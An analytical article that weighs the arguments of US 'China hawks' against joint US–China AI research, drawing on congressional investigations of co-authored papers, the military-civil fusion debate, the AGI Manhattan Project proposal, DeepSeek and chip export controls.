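# The China hawks' case against US–China AI research cooperation

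## What the hawks oppose and what they claim

The United States and China have had an official agreement on scientific cooperation since 1979. By 2015 Chinese scientists had become the most frequent foreign co-authors of American ones, according to *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, by Deborah Seligsohn and Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Researchers from the two countries also work together on artificial intelligence (AI), and a number of American lawmakers, officials and analysts want them to do much less of it. They hold that joint AI research passes capabilities to a military rival and lends standing to Chinese institutions. Some add that it weakens export controls, the laws that require a licence to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge to certain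 countries or organisations. Journalists often call these people China hawks, a loose label for anyone who favours firm limits on China's access to American technology.

### Forms of cooperation

"Cooperation" covers activities that pass on very different amounts of knowledge. Official talks pass on the least, because diplomats compare worries and perhaps agree on a rule but share no research. In an exchange of finished results, each side does its own work and then shows the other a paper or a safety test. Co-authors share more, because they also trade code, failed attempts and half-formed ideas for months beforehand. Joint projects on safety or on verification (methods for checking that another country is keeping an agreement about AI) pose a particular difficulty, because testing a model properly may require close access to it. The closest form of cooperation is a shared laboratory or institute,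 with common staff, students and equipment.

"Joint research" here means work in which Americans and Chinese produce results together, not official talks or the exchange of finished results. Hawks object most to shared institutes and to co-authorship with universities that also serve the Chinese military. Their objections have had effects. In September 2024 a House committee published a report on federally funded research that benefits China's military. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that the University of Michigan then ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and the University of California, Berkeley ended its partnership with Tsinghua University. Hawks object less to official talks, and some accept them if they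 are limited to safety.

### Who makes the case

The 2024 report came from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which also calls itself the Select Committee on China. The committee can hold hearings, demand documents and publish findings, but it cannot pass bills, so its recommendations are not binding unless Congress or a government department acts on them. It takes positions on chips as well as research. In February 2026 its chairman, the Michigan Republican John Moolenaar, co-signed a letter urging the administration to work with allies to restrict China's access to advanced chipmaking equipment (House Select Committee on China, 2026).

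The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a bipartisan advisory body that Congress created in October 2000. It reports annually on how trade with China affects national security and can recommend legislation. Its remit covers both chips and research, but its best-known AI proposal, a 2024 call for a "Manhattan Project", does not directly concern either.

Gregory Allen is an analyst at CSIS who previously worked on AI strategy at the Pentagon. He has no official power but has influence through his reports and testimony. His argument is about chips and the machines that make them, so accepting it doesn't commit anyone to a position on whether American professors should write papers with Chinese ones.

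Hawks also disagree with one another and with the Trump administration. In 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 AI chip to China. Officials and the company argued that Chinese firms would then depend on American technology instead of Huawei's. Moolenaar publicly opposed the sales. Senator Jim Banks, who favours chip restrictions, did not fight them, and his spokesperson said he "trusts the president's judgment", according to Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears*.

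### The four claims

The case against joint research consists of four claims. Not every hawk makes all four, and each claim depends on a premise that could be false even if the others are true.

**Joint work transfers knowledge.** Critics of the 1979 agreement say China used it to fill gaps in its research, train its people and build up its priority industries. *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024), a briefing by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, gives the evidence they rely on. It describes the Clean Energy Research Center, a ten-year joint effort that began in 2009 and involved more than 1,000 American participants. Officials on both sides praised the center, but some American firms complained that it fostered Chinese advantages in areas such as electric vehicles. The briefing also cites a 2017 count by American patent officials, who identified more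 than 400 Chinese patents tied to projects under the agreement that China had commercialised without commercial benefit to the United States.

Neither example concerns AI, and the patent count is evidence of who profited from joint work, not of a leak. For AI research meant for publication, the claim assumes that a Chinese partner learns something by working with Americans that it could not learn by reading the paper afterwards. This is plausible, because much of the skill in training a large model is knowing what not to try, and papers seldom record that. But the assumption gets weaker as Chinese laboratories improve, and Seligsohn and Kennedy argue that each side now learns from the other.

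Hawks often support this claim with cases of theft. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that witnesses at a Select Committee hearing in June 2026 said decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, while others cautioned against broad anti-China measures. Theft and collaboration overlap only partly. A visiting researcher may have better opportunities to steal than a stranger does, but hackers don't depend on collaboration, so ending joint papers would not stop them.

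**The knowledge goes on to the army.** The hawks say this happens through military-civil fusion, the Chinese state policy of moving technology, people and money between civilian and military organisations. They assume that a civilian partner gives the People's Liberation Army (PLA) something it would otherwise lack, or would get much later. Their case depends mostly on this claim, because without it their objection to the transfer of knowledge would be only commercial.

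**Cooperation gives Chinese institutions standing and Beijing bargaining power.** A partnership with a famous American university may help a Chinese one recruit students and raise money. And once Washington values a joint programme, Beijing can threaten to end it, or ask for looser export controls in return for continuing. Defenders of cooperation partly concede the claim about standing. Seligsohn and Kennedy credit the "bilateral imprimatur" of the 1979 agreement with a flourishing of joint science at every level. The claim about bargaining holds only if American officials would give something up to keep the research going. The Congressional Research Service mentions two cases in which China withheld cooperation. China reportedly held back influenza strains that American vaccine makers needed, and in 2019 it cut off access to US-funded coronavirus work in Wuhan. The Service doesn't report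 that Beijing won a concession in either case, and the bargaining claim seems to have the least evidence of any the hawks make.

**A lead is worth more than what cooperation yields.** This claim assumes that the United States is ahead, that less joint research would help keep it ahead, and that the time gained is worth more than the research forgone. The third assumption can be measured. Seligsohn and Kennedy quote a research group that found "a broad adverse effect on scientific productivity" from the decline in contacts with China, including in fields with no bearing on national security. That finding covers science as a whole, and the balance in AI could differ. The second assumption is harder to test. If Chinese developers are held back by a lack of compute (the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run AI models), a joint paper would help them far less than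 a shipment of chips. That would favour Allen's kind of argument over the case against joint research.

### Military-civil fusion

McFaul and colleagues trace military-civil fusion to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged China's arms manufacturers to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present name in 2007. Under Xi Jinping the emphasis has reversed, and civilian firms and universities are now supposed to strengthen the military. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a brief from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), read Xi's attention to the policy as a sign of weakness. They argue that he made fusion a national strategy because progress had stalled. Sluggish state-owned companies dominated the defence sector, and thirty years of reform had done little to open it.

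Civilian work can reach the PLA in several ways. The most ordinary is a contract, which a company or university wins by bidding to supply a product the military has advertised for. Universities are also a channel. According to Kania and Laskai, several hundred of them take military money, teach military students or do defence research. More than 35 state-backed investment funds, with a planned total of over $68.5 billion, put money into firms whose work has military uses, although some appear not to have spent what they raised. Officials can also press a company to hand over a technology. Even without any policy, PLA engineers can read published papers and download released models, as anyone else can.

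American officials have sometimes described military-civil fusion as automatic. In January 2020 Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, said that Chinese companies and researchers must, "under penalty of law, share technology with the Chinese military". Kania and Laskai found no such law. The Communist Party's constitution has mentioned fusion since 2017, in a list of strategies for party members to carry out, and a dedicated statute was still in draft in 2020. They concede that China's security laws impose broad and vague duties to assist the state, and that the party-state needs no law to get a particular technology it badly wants. But they argue that coercion works poorly as a routine method because firms stall. When regulators asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, for example, it printed the data out on paper. As of 2019, Chinese experts estimated that only 2 percent of the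 country's private high-tech enterprises did any defence work, mostly in auxiliary roles, up from less than 1 percent in 2010.

Neither author dismisses the worry. In Defense One (2021), they wrote that Chinese companies had several times acquired sensitive technology and secretly transferred it to the military. Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, told the Commission that the policy was a "consequential component" of Beijing's strategy to overtake the United States. But the 2021 brief rejects the inference that almost any collaboration between American and Chinese researchers will end up helping the PLA.

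Newer evidence is more favourable to the hawks. McFaul and colleagues at CSET collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and looked closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two. State-owned arms companies and universities with old military ties still led the list. But 243 of the 338 were firms that reported no state ownership, most of them founded after 2010, and together they won 764 contracts. This is consistent with the 2 percent estimate, which is the share of private high-tech firms that work for the military. The CSET figure is the share of the military's repeat AI suppliers that reported no state ownership, and those few hundred firms are a small part of China's technology sector.

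For joint research, the universities in the data matter more than the firms. Shanghai Jiao Tong won 15 contracts and Tsinghua seven, which is unsurprising because both have signed agreements with defence companies. Before choosing a partner, American institutions can consult the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's tracker of Chinese universities. The tracker rated East China Normal University "low risk", but the university won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned platforms navigate. Of the 51 universities with two or more contracts, 14 had a medium or low rating and eight were missing from the tracker. So an American professor who did the recommended checks could still end up with a partner that builds things for the PLA.

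The study tracks contracts, so it cannot show that anything from a joint project ended up in a military product. The sums are small: contracts with a stated value totalled $535.5 million, and research institutions averaged about $161,000 each. The data exclude classified purchases, so they probably understate the PLA's buying. McFaul and colleagues at CSET say it is unclear whether the fusion policy caused the pattern they found, whereas Lee (2025), in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy*, a Marine Corps University journal article, credits the policy with speeding up the PLA's modernisation. McFaul and colleagues also warn that blanket restrictions on work with Chinese universities could damage American science. Their evidence makes it harder to assume that a university is safe because it is civilian, but it does not show that joint research with such a university usually reaches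 the army.

In November 2026 the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee released their *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), which is mainly about American businesses that use Chinese AI models. A short annex covers Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer already on the Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a special licence. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the annex alleges that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the unit and the company, but they don't say what the visitors discussed. The report also has a classified annex, which may contain more.

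Visits are weak evidence of what passed between the two sides. The same report cites firmer evidence of military interest, an October 2024 purchasing notice that called for Zhipu's models on a military office network. But Zhipu releases models for anyone to download, so the PLA could run one without contacting the company. The allegation also concerns only a Chinese firm and its own country's military. It supports the view that little separates the two, but it doesn't show whether American research partners supply any of what the military gets from such firms.

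### Published research and the science agreement

American export rules cover knowledge as well as goods. An engineer who explains a controlled technology to a Chinese colleague may need a licence, even if they are both in California. But the rules largely exempt fundamental research, meaning research that the researchers intend to publish and have accepted no secrecy restrictions on. An American and a Chinese professor who devise a new training method and publish it therefore generally need no licence, even if the Chinese professor's university is on the Entity List. The exemption does not cover equipment, such as an advanced chip sent to the Chinese professor, or a company's unpublished code that somebody brings into the project. Hawks see a gap in the exemption because it depends on whether the researchers intend to publish, not on who their partners are. Defenders usually reply that little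 can leak from research that will be published anyway, which is persuasive for the finished paper but less so for the months of work before it.

The 1979 US–China science agreement lapsed in August 2024, and the two governments renewed it for five years that December. The State Department said the new version covers only basic research and excludes work to develop critical and emerging technologies, as McKenzie (2024) reported for the American Institute of Physics. Those technologies include AI and quantum computing, according to the Associated Press's *U.S. updates science pact with PRC to reflect security threats*.

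Specialists who have read the published text describe the change less directly. Seligsohn and Kennedy list three main revisions: the agreement now covers only work between the two governments, protects visiting scientists, and includes an annex on data sharing. They mention no clause on AI. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), a post on a blog about Chinese intellectual property law, describes a narrower scope that avoids sensitive technologies and a requirement to clear joint work within the American government beforehand. The exclusion of AI therefore seems to come more from the State Department's account of the agreement and from that clearance requirement than from an explicit ban.

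The restriction to government work may matter more, because scientists outside government do most of the joint work. Earlier versions of the agreement also encouraged cooperation between universities. The renewed agreement neither supports nor forbids it. Joint AI research by two university laboratories falls outside the agreement and, if they intend to publish it, largely outside the export rules too.

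## The House Select Committee's investigations of joint research

American public money funds much of the joint work between university laboratories, and the Select Committee has used funding records to trace that work. Between September 2024 and December 2025, the committee published three investigations of papers that federally funded researchers wrote with Chinese partners. The investigations cover all the sciences, and AI is only a small part of them, but they are probably the fullest evidence the hawks have that joint research helps China's military.

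### How the committee counted

Scientific papers usually name their funders and each author's employer. The committee's staff searched for papers that combined American government funding with a Chinese institution. The first report, House Select Committee on the CCP's *CCP on the Quad* (2024), examined a decade of papers that credited funding from the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. Republican majority staff wrote it with the House education committee, so it does not represent the views of the Democratic members. For the second, House Select Committee on the CCP's *Fox in the Henhouse*, staff searched the commercial database Dimensions, then used mainly Chinese-language sources to look for the partners' military links. For the third, House Select Committee on China's *Containment Breach* (2025), the committee worked with the House intelligence committee and examined the Energy Department,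 which runs 17 national laboratories.

| Report | Funder | Period of papers | Papers with Chinese partners | Papers with defence-linked partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CCP on the Quad*, September 2024 | Pentagon | 2014–2024 | 8,829 | more than 2,000 |
| *Fox in the Henhouse*, September 2025 | Pentagon | June 2023–June 2025 | about 1,400 | over 700 |
| *Containment Breach*, December 2025 | Energy Department | June 2023–June 2025 | about 4,350 | about 2,200 |

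The last column depends on what counts as a defence link. The committee's category, "China's defense research and industrial base", includes clear cases such as the PLA's own institutes, the state-owned arms companies and the nuclear weapons complex. It also includes the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities with close, long-standing ties to the arms industry. But it also covers some 60 universities that a state defence-industry agency helps to supervise, including Tsinghua and Peking, the two most famous in the country. A Tsinghua chemist who does no military work therefore counts the same as a warhead designer. The 2024 report sorts universities into four tiers by how closely they serve the military, but its headline total does not separate them.

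The share of defence-linked papers also differs between the reports, rising from about a quarter in the 2024 report to half in the 2025 one. The share seems unlikely to have really doubled, because the Select Committee also cites a survey by naval investigators that already put it at about half for 2019 to 2024. The staff more likely classified partners differently the second time.

AI and autonomy account for 695 of the 8,829 papers in the first investigation, or 8 percent, compared with 2,194 for advanced materials. The yearly number of Pentagon-funded papers with Chinese co-authors peaked in 2018, and the committee expected a little over 500 in 2024. Such cooperation was therefore shrinking well before the first report came out.

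Some of the entries are hard to defend on any definition. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Investigation Reveals Energy Department Collaborated with China's Military on Research* (2025), scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the University of Tennessee published a 2023 paper on electronic conductivity with China Electronic Technology Group Corporation. The company is a state-owned defence conglomerate that the Treasury and the Pentagon had both listed as a Chinese military company by 2021.

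### What the $2.5 billion measures

The House Select Committee on China's press release on its 2025 findings, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), gives a much larger figure for the Pentagon projects, more than $2.5 billion, under a headline that describes the money as "Used to Fund Chinese Military Apparatus". It also gives the number of papers with Chinese defence entities as about 800, compared with "over 700" in the report.

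The $2.5 billion is the value of American grants and does not measure money sent to China. Such a grant typically pays for several years of salaries, equipment and students at an American university, and its whole value is counted even if it funded only one paper with a Chinese co-author. The Select Committee also says that the Pentagon awarded many of the grants before the two-year period began. The number of grants is unclear. The Republic's *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military*, an Associated Press story, describes the $2.5 billion as the value of some 700 defence grants that funded the papers, but the report mentions only "over 300".

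### A paper on Markov decision processes

The first case study in the 2025 report concerns an AI paper, *On the Detection of Markov Decision Processes*, published in a journal that year. The Select Committee says that the Office of Naval Research, the Army Research Office and NASA funded the paper, and that its authors came from two American universities, Texas at Austin and Arizona State, and two Chinese ones, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Beihang. Beihang is one of the Seven Sons and has been on the Entity List since 2001 for its work on rockets and unmanned aircraft. The Navy grant is titled "Attack-Resilient Mission Planning for Swarms of Autonomous Systems".

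A Markov decision process is a standard mathematical model of making choices under uncertainty. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each possible next state. *On the Detection of Markov Decision Processes* (Duan, Savas and colleagues, 2021) studies a decision-maker who has several such models of one system and does not know which is true. The models share their states and actions but may differ in their probabilities. In the paper's example, a shop's software has a separate model for each type of customer. It recommends products and uses the customer's purchases to try to identify their type. The problem is whether there is a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that will reveal the true model if it runs for long enough.

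With two models, the answer depends on how much their predictions overlap, which the paper measures with a quantity called the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

B(t, π) = Σ √( P₁(h) × P₂(h) )

The sum runs over every history h, a sequence of states and actions over t steps. P₁(h) and P₂(h) are the probabilities of that history under the first and second model when the decision-maker follows policy π. B is 1 if the two models make identical predictions and 0 if no history could come from both. B never rises as the observation gets longer, and the chance of picking the wrong model approaches zero in the long run if and only if B does. Duan and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition for a policy that achieves this, an efficient algorithm for finding one, and an extension to more than two models.

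The alleged military uses are autonomous systems, electronic warfare, cyber defence and directing surveillance. These are plausible, since the paper mentions detecting computer intrusions, and a swarm of drones might well need to identify what kind of opponent it faces. But the committee's list describes general uses of Markov decision processes, which are textbook material. The list includes no Chinese weapon or military project that used this result.

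The dates are a bigger problem for the committee. The version Duan and colleagues posted online in December 2021 already contained the condition and the algorithms. The five authors were then at Texas, Oxford and Arizona State, and none gave a Chinese address. The Navy grant began in August 2022 and the Army grant in August 2023, so anyone in the PLA could have read the main results before either grant existed. The 2025 version most likely lists Chinese universities because two of the authors had since taken jobs there. The grants may have paid for later revisions, but a ban on co-authorship would not have kept the central idea from anyone.

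The committee also makes a legal complaint that does not depend on any leak. The Wolf Amendment bars NASA from bilateral cooperation with China unless Congress authorises it and the FBI certifies it. The committee says the paper "may" break this rule. The report does not settle whether a paper by former colleagues counts as bilateral cooperation.

### Song-Chun Zhu

The case of Song-Chun Zhu gives the hawks stronger support. Zhu, a computer vision specialist, taught at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) from 2002 and now leads a Chinese effort to build AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people across all kinds of mental work). A Newsweek investigation found at least $30 million in federal grants for research that he led. In response, the Select Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee opened an inquiry into his funding in January 2024, as McKenzie reported, and asked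 UCLA, the National Science Foundation and the Pentagon for documents.

*CCP on the Quad* describes a "Researcher 2" whose career matches Zhu's, though it does not name him. The Select Committee reports that Researcher 2 founded an institute near Wuhan in 2004, which in 2008 took on a project under a Chinese state programme for advanced military technology. He joined several of China's talent programmes, which recruit scientists abroad. His Pentagon-funded work at UCLA included robot platforms for intelligence and surveillance. In 2017 he founded a company in Los Angeles, drawing on work supported by a half-million-dollar National Science Foundation grant, and soon moved it to China. The company raised more than $60 million from Chinese state-owned enterprises.

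In 2020 he left for Beijing, where he took chairs at Peking and Tsinghua universities and founded the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The institute hired more than 30 scientists with American or British training, many of them from his UCLA group. He also began training doctoral students at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons. In a 2023 address to a Chinese political advisory body, he said that AGI would be an "ace in the hole" in international technological competition.

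UCLA told the committee that Zhu went on unpaid leave in November 2020, retired in October 2022 and had received no outside research funding through the university since the leave began. The lawmakers' complaint about the later period concerns a project that Zhu had "once led", which received $1.2 million from the Office of Naval Research in 2021, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C, China Select Committees Launch Inquiry into Taxpayer Funding Streams*. Both statements can be true if someone else had taken over the project.

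Zhu's career shows knowledge moving to China in a way that the Markov paper does not. He took with him two decades of experience and a good part of a research group, neither of which a published paper could have replaced. The evidence of military benefit is thinner, since the committee documents his posts and patriotic speeches but no weapon or PLA system that came out of his American work. Most of the transfer happened because he and his students moved, which they could have done without writing a paper with anyone in China. The connection to joint research is that he held American grants for years while building institutions in China, and the committee found at least seven recent papers by researchers at his Beijing institute that credited American military funding.

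### What a shared byline can show

A co-authorship count shows that two people worked on the same paper, where they were employed and which agencies they acknowledged, but not who contributed what. The Select Committee explains in a footnote to its 2024 report that the Pentagon usually funds a researcher to work on a topic, and the researcher then finds partners for parts of the project or particular papers. The count also cannot show whether the Chinese side learned anything it would not have read in the journal a few months later.

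The Select Committee argues that the paper is the least valuable part of a collaboration. It says a partner also gets hands-on laboratory work, raw data, unpublished findings and conversation with leading experts, and can ask pointed questions and see early where American military research is heading. Much of this is persuasive. It applies most to experimental fields and the training of large AI models, and less to theoretical work like the Markov paper, which sets out its proofs in full. The point about seeing where research is heading is weaker than it sounds, because the titles and dates of these grants are on a public government website, where the committee's own staff found them.

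The committee's best evidence that China learned from joint research comes from materials science. It obtained a document, which it attributes to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, describing an American professor's 12-year partnership with Wuhan University of Technology. The document credits the partnership with "leading China to develop new materials and technologies" for advanced weapons. Institutions tend to exaggerate when they praise their partners, but this is a Chinese source claiming a military gain from joint work. The committee offers nothing comparable for AI. It also recommends that the Pentagon conduct damage assessments to establish whether results from the affected grants fed into controlled or classified American programmes and whether China's military also obtained them, which suggests that nobody has yet shown this for most of the 1,400 papers.

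### Replies from universities and agencies

The universities have mostly given way. Berkeley gave up its joint institute with Tsinghua, and Georgia Tech decided to close the one it ran in Shenzhen with Tianjin University, which is on the Entity List. Both contested the committee's charge that they had failed to report Chinese money properly, arguing that the institutes were separate legal entities. But Berkeley admitted reporting gifts from a Tsinghua foundation late, and Georgia Tech admitted leaving out a $17 million contract by mistake.

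The committee's account is the main source for the Pentagon's position. Pentagon officials rely on a 1985 presidential directive that leaves unclassified fundamental research open, and they argue that more limits on foreign collaboration would stifle innovation. They also treat grants that began before a new rule as exempt from it. The Energy Department did not immediately respond to the December 2025 report, according to Klepper and Tang of the Associated Press.

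In 2024 the Select Committee accepted that the 1985 directive was appropriate for most fields but wanted exceptions for sensitive ones. A year later it called the directive outdated and rejected limits that covered only a list of critical technologies, arguing that China had become adept at turning civilian science to military use. In March 2026 its chairman, Moolenaar, alleged that several recipients of National Science Foundation grants for protecting research had themselves worked with scholars linked to the PLA, according to *Recipients of Federal Research Security Funding Partnered With Chinese Military Universities* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute.

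Defenders of joint work often say that Americans learn as much from it as the Chinese do. The Select Committee replies that nobody has studied this across defence research, by interviewing the scientists or checking whether the Pentagon used what they learned. That criticism is fair, but the committee hasn't measured either side's gains either. The research on scientific productivity that Seligsohn and Kennedy cite suggests that the American gains are real, but it doesn't show how large they are in AI or whether China's are larger.

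### The SAFE Research Act

Moolenaar introduced the Securing American Funding and Expertise from Adversarial Research Exploitation Act, or SAFE Research Act, alongside the 2025 report. As the Select Committee summarises it, the bill has four main parts:

- No federal agency could fund a science or technology project whose leader had, in the previous five years, a prohibited affiliation with a "hostile foreign entity". Teaching, research, advisory work and "other collaboration" could all count.
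- The Pentagon could not fund any university with an active partnership with such an entity, including agreements to share data or facilities.
- Applicants would have to disclose five years of collaborations, travel, gifts and funding from adversary countries.
- Federally funded researchers could not share unpublished results or expertise with prohibited entities, even after their grants ended.

Agency heads could waive the prohibitions case by case, provided they notified Congress.

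The rule on unpublished expertise follows from the committee's argument about know-how, but it would be the hardest to enforce because people share expertise in conversation. The rule on affiliations is easier to apply and could apply broadly. If agencies read "other collaboration" to include coauthoring a paper, an American who published with a former student now at Beihang might lose the right to lead federally funded projects for five years. Under the bill, Zhu could not have led new federal projects while he held posts at Chinese defence universities, but the bill would not have stopped him from moving to Beijing.

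The House passed the legislation in 2025, but negotiators left it out of that year's defence policy bill, as Klepper and Tang reported in December. Any part that has not become law when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

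## The AGI Manhattan Project proposal, chip controls and DeepSeek

In November 2024, two months after the Select Committee's first report on joint papers, the Commission called on Congress to create a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI before China could. This was the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners voted to approve.

### The evidence for a race

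Under the proposal, Congress would fund leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with them. The defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the Pentagon's purchasing system, so suppliers would have to fill those orders first. The recommendation does not specify who would control the finished system. It also defines AGI loosely, as systems that are "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. A machine could meet the first standard without meeting the second.

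Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Critics replied that the report, at nearly 800 pages, mentioned AGI only where it recommended an American race. The chapter behind the proposal, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), largely supports the criticism. It documents great ambition, including a 2017 state plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and PLA contracts for autonomous vehicles and surveillance. But wanting to lead an industry is different from trying to build AGI, and the chapter's survey of Chinese chips, computing power, models and data identifies no national AGI programme. The Commission also judged that the United States was ahead in most of these areas. In April 2024 the chairman of Alibaba said Chinese firms were at least two years behind.

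Somewhat better evidence of a Chinese race to AGI came from Song-Chun Zhu's institute in Beijing, which has state backing and works on AGI, and from the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who said in 2023 that AGI was the company's aim. Still, a few organisations pursuing AGI don't amount to a national race. Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told the Select Committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers wanted to put AI to use and that AGI was not their goal.

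Two commissioners defended the proposal to Axios in February 2025. Michael Kuiken, who had first suggested it, said Washington should assume China could surprise it at any time and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China had moved ahead. Randall Schriver said complacency would worry him more than light regulation. Both were arguing from uncertainty, which does seem to justify some preparation. But the same argument would justify a crash programme whatever China was doing. It also leaves out the possibility that an American crash programme would push Beijing into the race the Commission feared.

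### From racing to refusing cooperation

Joint research is only a small part of the chapter's account of AI. The Commission lists research partnerships, research centres abroad and incentives for skilled workers among the ways China obtains foreign technology. Elsewhere it treats international collaboration as a sign of strength, and credits the United States with 132,672 AI articles with foreign co-authors and China with 114,333. It calls Beijing's part in AI safety talks "surface-level" but does not ask Washington to abandon them.

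The Commission asked Congress to require prior approval of Chinese involvement, including research, in biotechnology companies operating in the United States. The chapter makes no equivalent request for AI, so reading the Manhattan Project proposal as a call to end joint AI research is an inference. It is a natural inference, because a government that treated AGI like the atomic bomb would be unlikely to invite Chinese scientists to help build it. But that government could keep one project secret while letting universities publish with Chinese colleagues, and it could still negotiate about safety during a race.

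### The 2025 and 2026 reports

A year later the Commission's most prominent technology proposal concerned quantum computing. It urged Congress to set up a large initiative to stay ahead of China in quantum technology and AI (Breaking Defense, *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China*, 2025). Its AI chip proposals were more practical. *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists tracking devices for advanced chips and an intelligence unit inside the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. The Commission also suggested letting customers in countries such as China rent access to some controlled chips instead of receiving them.

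It is unclear whether the Commission repeated the AGI proposal in 2025, because its second recommendation that year, on advanced technology competition, is classified. In the ChinaTalk podcast interview *The China Commission's Report*, the host asked Kuiken whether the recommendation was another Manhattan Project. Kuiken referred him to the classified annex and said the Commission had been "way ahead of the curve" in 2024. The host replied that private investors had since done the job without the government. Spending forecasts support the host's point. In his December 2025 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Gregory Allen said five American companies would probably spend more than $450 billion on AI in 2026, compared with $326 billion in today's money for the whole Apollo programme. The testimony also contains his later view of chip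 controls.

Schriver is now the Commission's chair and Kuiken its vice chair. The Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November, has a chapter on China's attempt to control the whole AI supply chain, from silicon wafers to finished models. The Commission's published list of topics does not mention AGI. *Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper from March, keeps the 2024 definition of AGI but is mostly about factories. Chinese manufacturers collect valuable data by using AI in production, and the paper warns that controls on training chips may not remove that advantage. The Commission's emphasis seems to have moved from a race for one decisive invention to supply chains and industrial use, at least in its unclassified work.

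### DeepSeek and the reaction in Washington

DeepSeek, which belongs to the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a model that works through a problem in writing before answering. Within a week, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a single day.

Much of the alarm came from a cost estimate in DeepSeek's paper on V3, the model underlying R1. The company had used 2,788,000 hours of chip time, which it priced at $2 an hour:

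2,788,000 × $2 = $5.576 million

DeepSeek had stated clearly that the figure covered only the final training run, which excluded the hundreds of experiments before it and the further training after it. The figure still seemed to show that a Chinese laboratory could match American ones for almost nothing. The chip consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent had spent $1.63 billion on servers.

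Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, responded within days, introducing the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act on 29 January. According to his office's summary, it would prohibit American companies from doing AI research in China or with Chinese companies, trading AI technology with China, or investing in Chinese AI. Hawley's bill would cover research that companies pay for themselves, whereas the SAFE Research Act would work mainly through federal grants. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and, like the SAFE Research Act, will lapse if the present Congress does not pass it.

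The Select Committee published its own investigation, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, in April 2025. According to Tech Policy Press' *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*, the committee alleged that DeepSeek had used Nvidia H100 chips, which American companies may not sell to China. The committee also judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had copied capabilities from American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Both allegations are serious, but neither involves joint research between Americans and Chinese. Of these responses, only Hawley's bill targeted joint research, and the DeepSeek episode gives it little support.

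### Allen's argument for chip controls

Allen began his March 2025 CSIS report, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, by rejecting the idea that R1 was propaganda or mere theft. American researchers had already reproduced some of DeepSeek's results. Its savings came from better algorithms and model designs, some of which American firms had found privately and some of which were new. DeepSeek's engineers had also worked below Nvidia's standard software to program the chips more directly, which is difficult and rarely done. Allen thought the savings fit a long trend and were surprising only because they came from a Chinese laboratory.

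That laboratory nevertheless depended on American chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which chips exchange data, so Nvidia could avoid the restriction by getting under either limit. It made the A800 for Chinese customers by blowing fuses in finished A100 chips, which slowed the exchange of data without reducing processing power. DeepSeek reported using the H800, a similarly modified H100, for V3. Officials knew by December 2022 that these sales were defeating the policy, but they did not close the gap until October 2023. Chinese firms bought huge numbers of the chips in the meantime.

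Allen therefore argued that the controls would act with a delay. A model released in January 2025 could rely on chips bought legally in 2023, so its success did not show that the corrected rules had failed. He expected the effect to grow as American firms built larger data centres with newer chips while Chinese manufacturers remained stuck with older production methods. This is plausible, but it also lets defenders of the controls attribute almost any Chinese success to an earlier loophole. The argument becomes harder to sustain with each year after October 2023.

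He thought a lasting lead would require Washington to prevent large-scale smuggling and stop Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC from producing a real alternative to Nvidia, and that controls could only slow China on both fronts. Even with "extremely aggressive" controls, he thought it unrealistic to expect a lead of more than a year or two. He wrote that the United States should use that time to reach AGI first and then turn the victory into more durable advantages, a position close to the Commission's.

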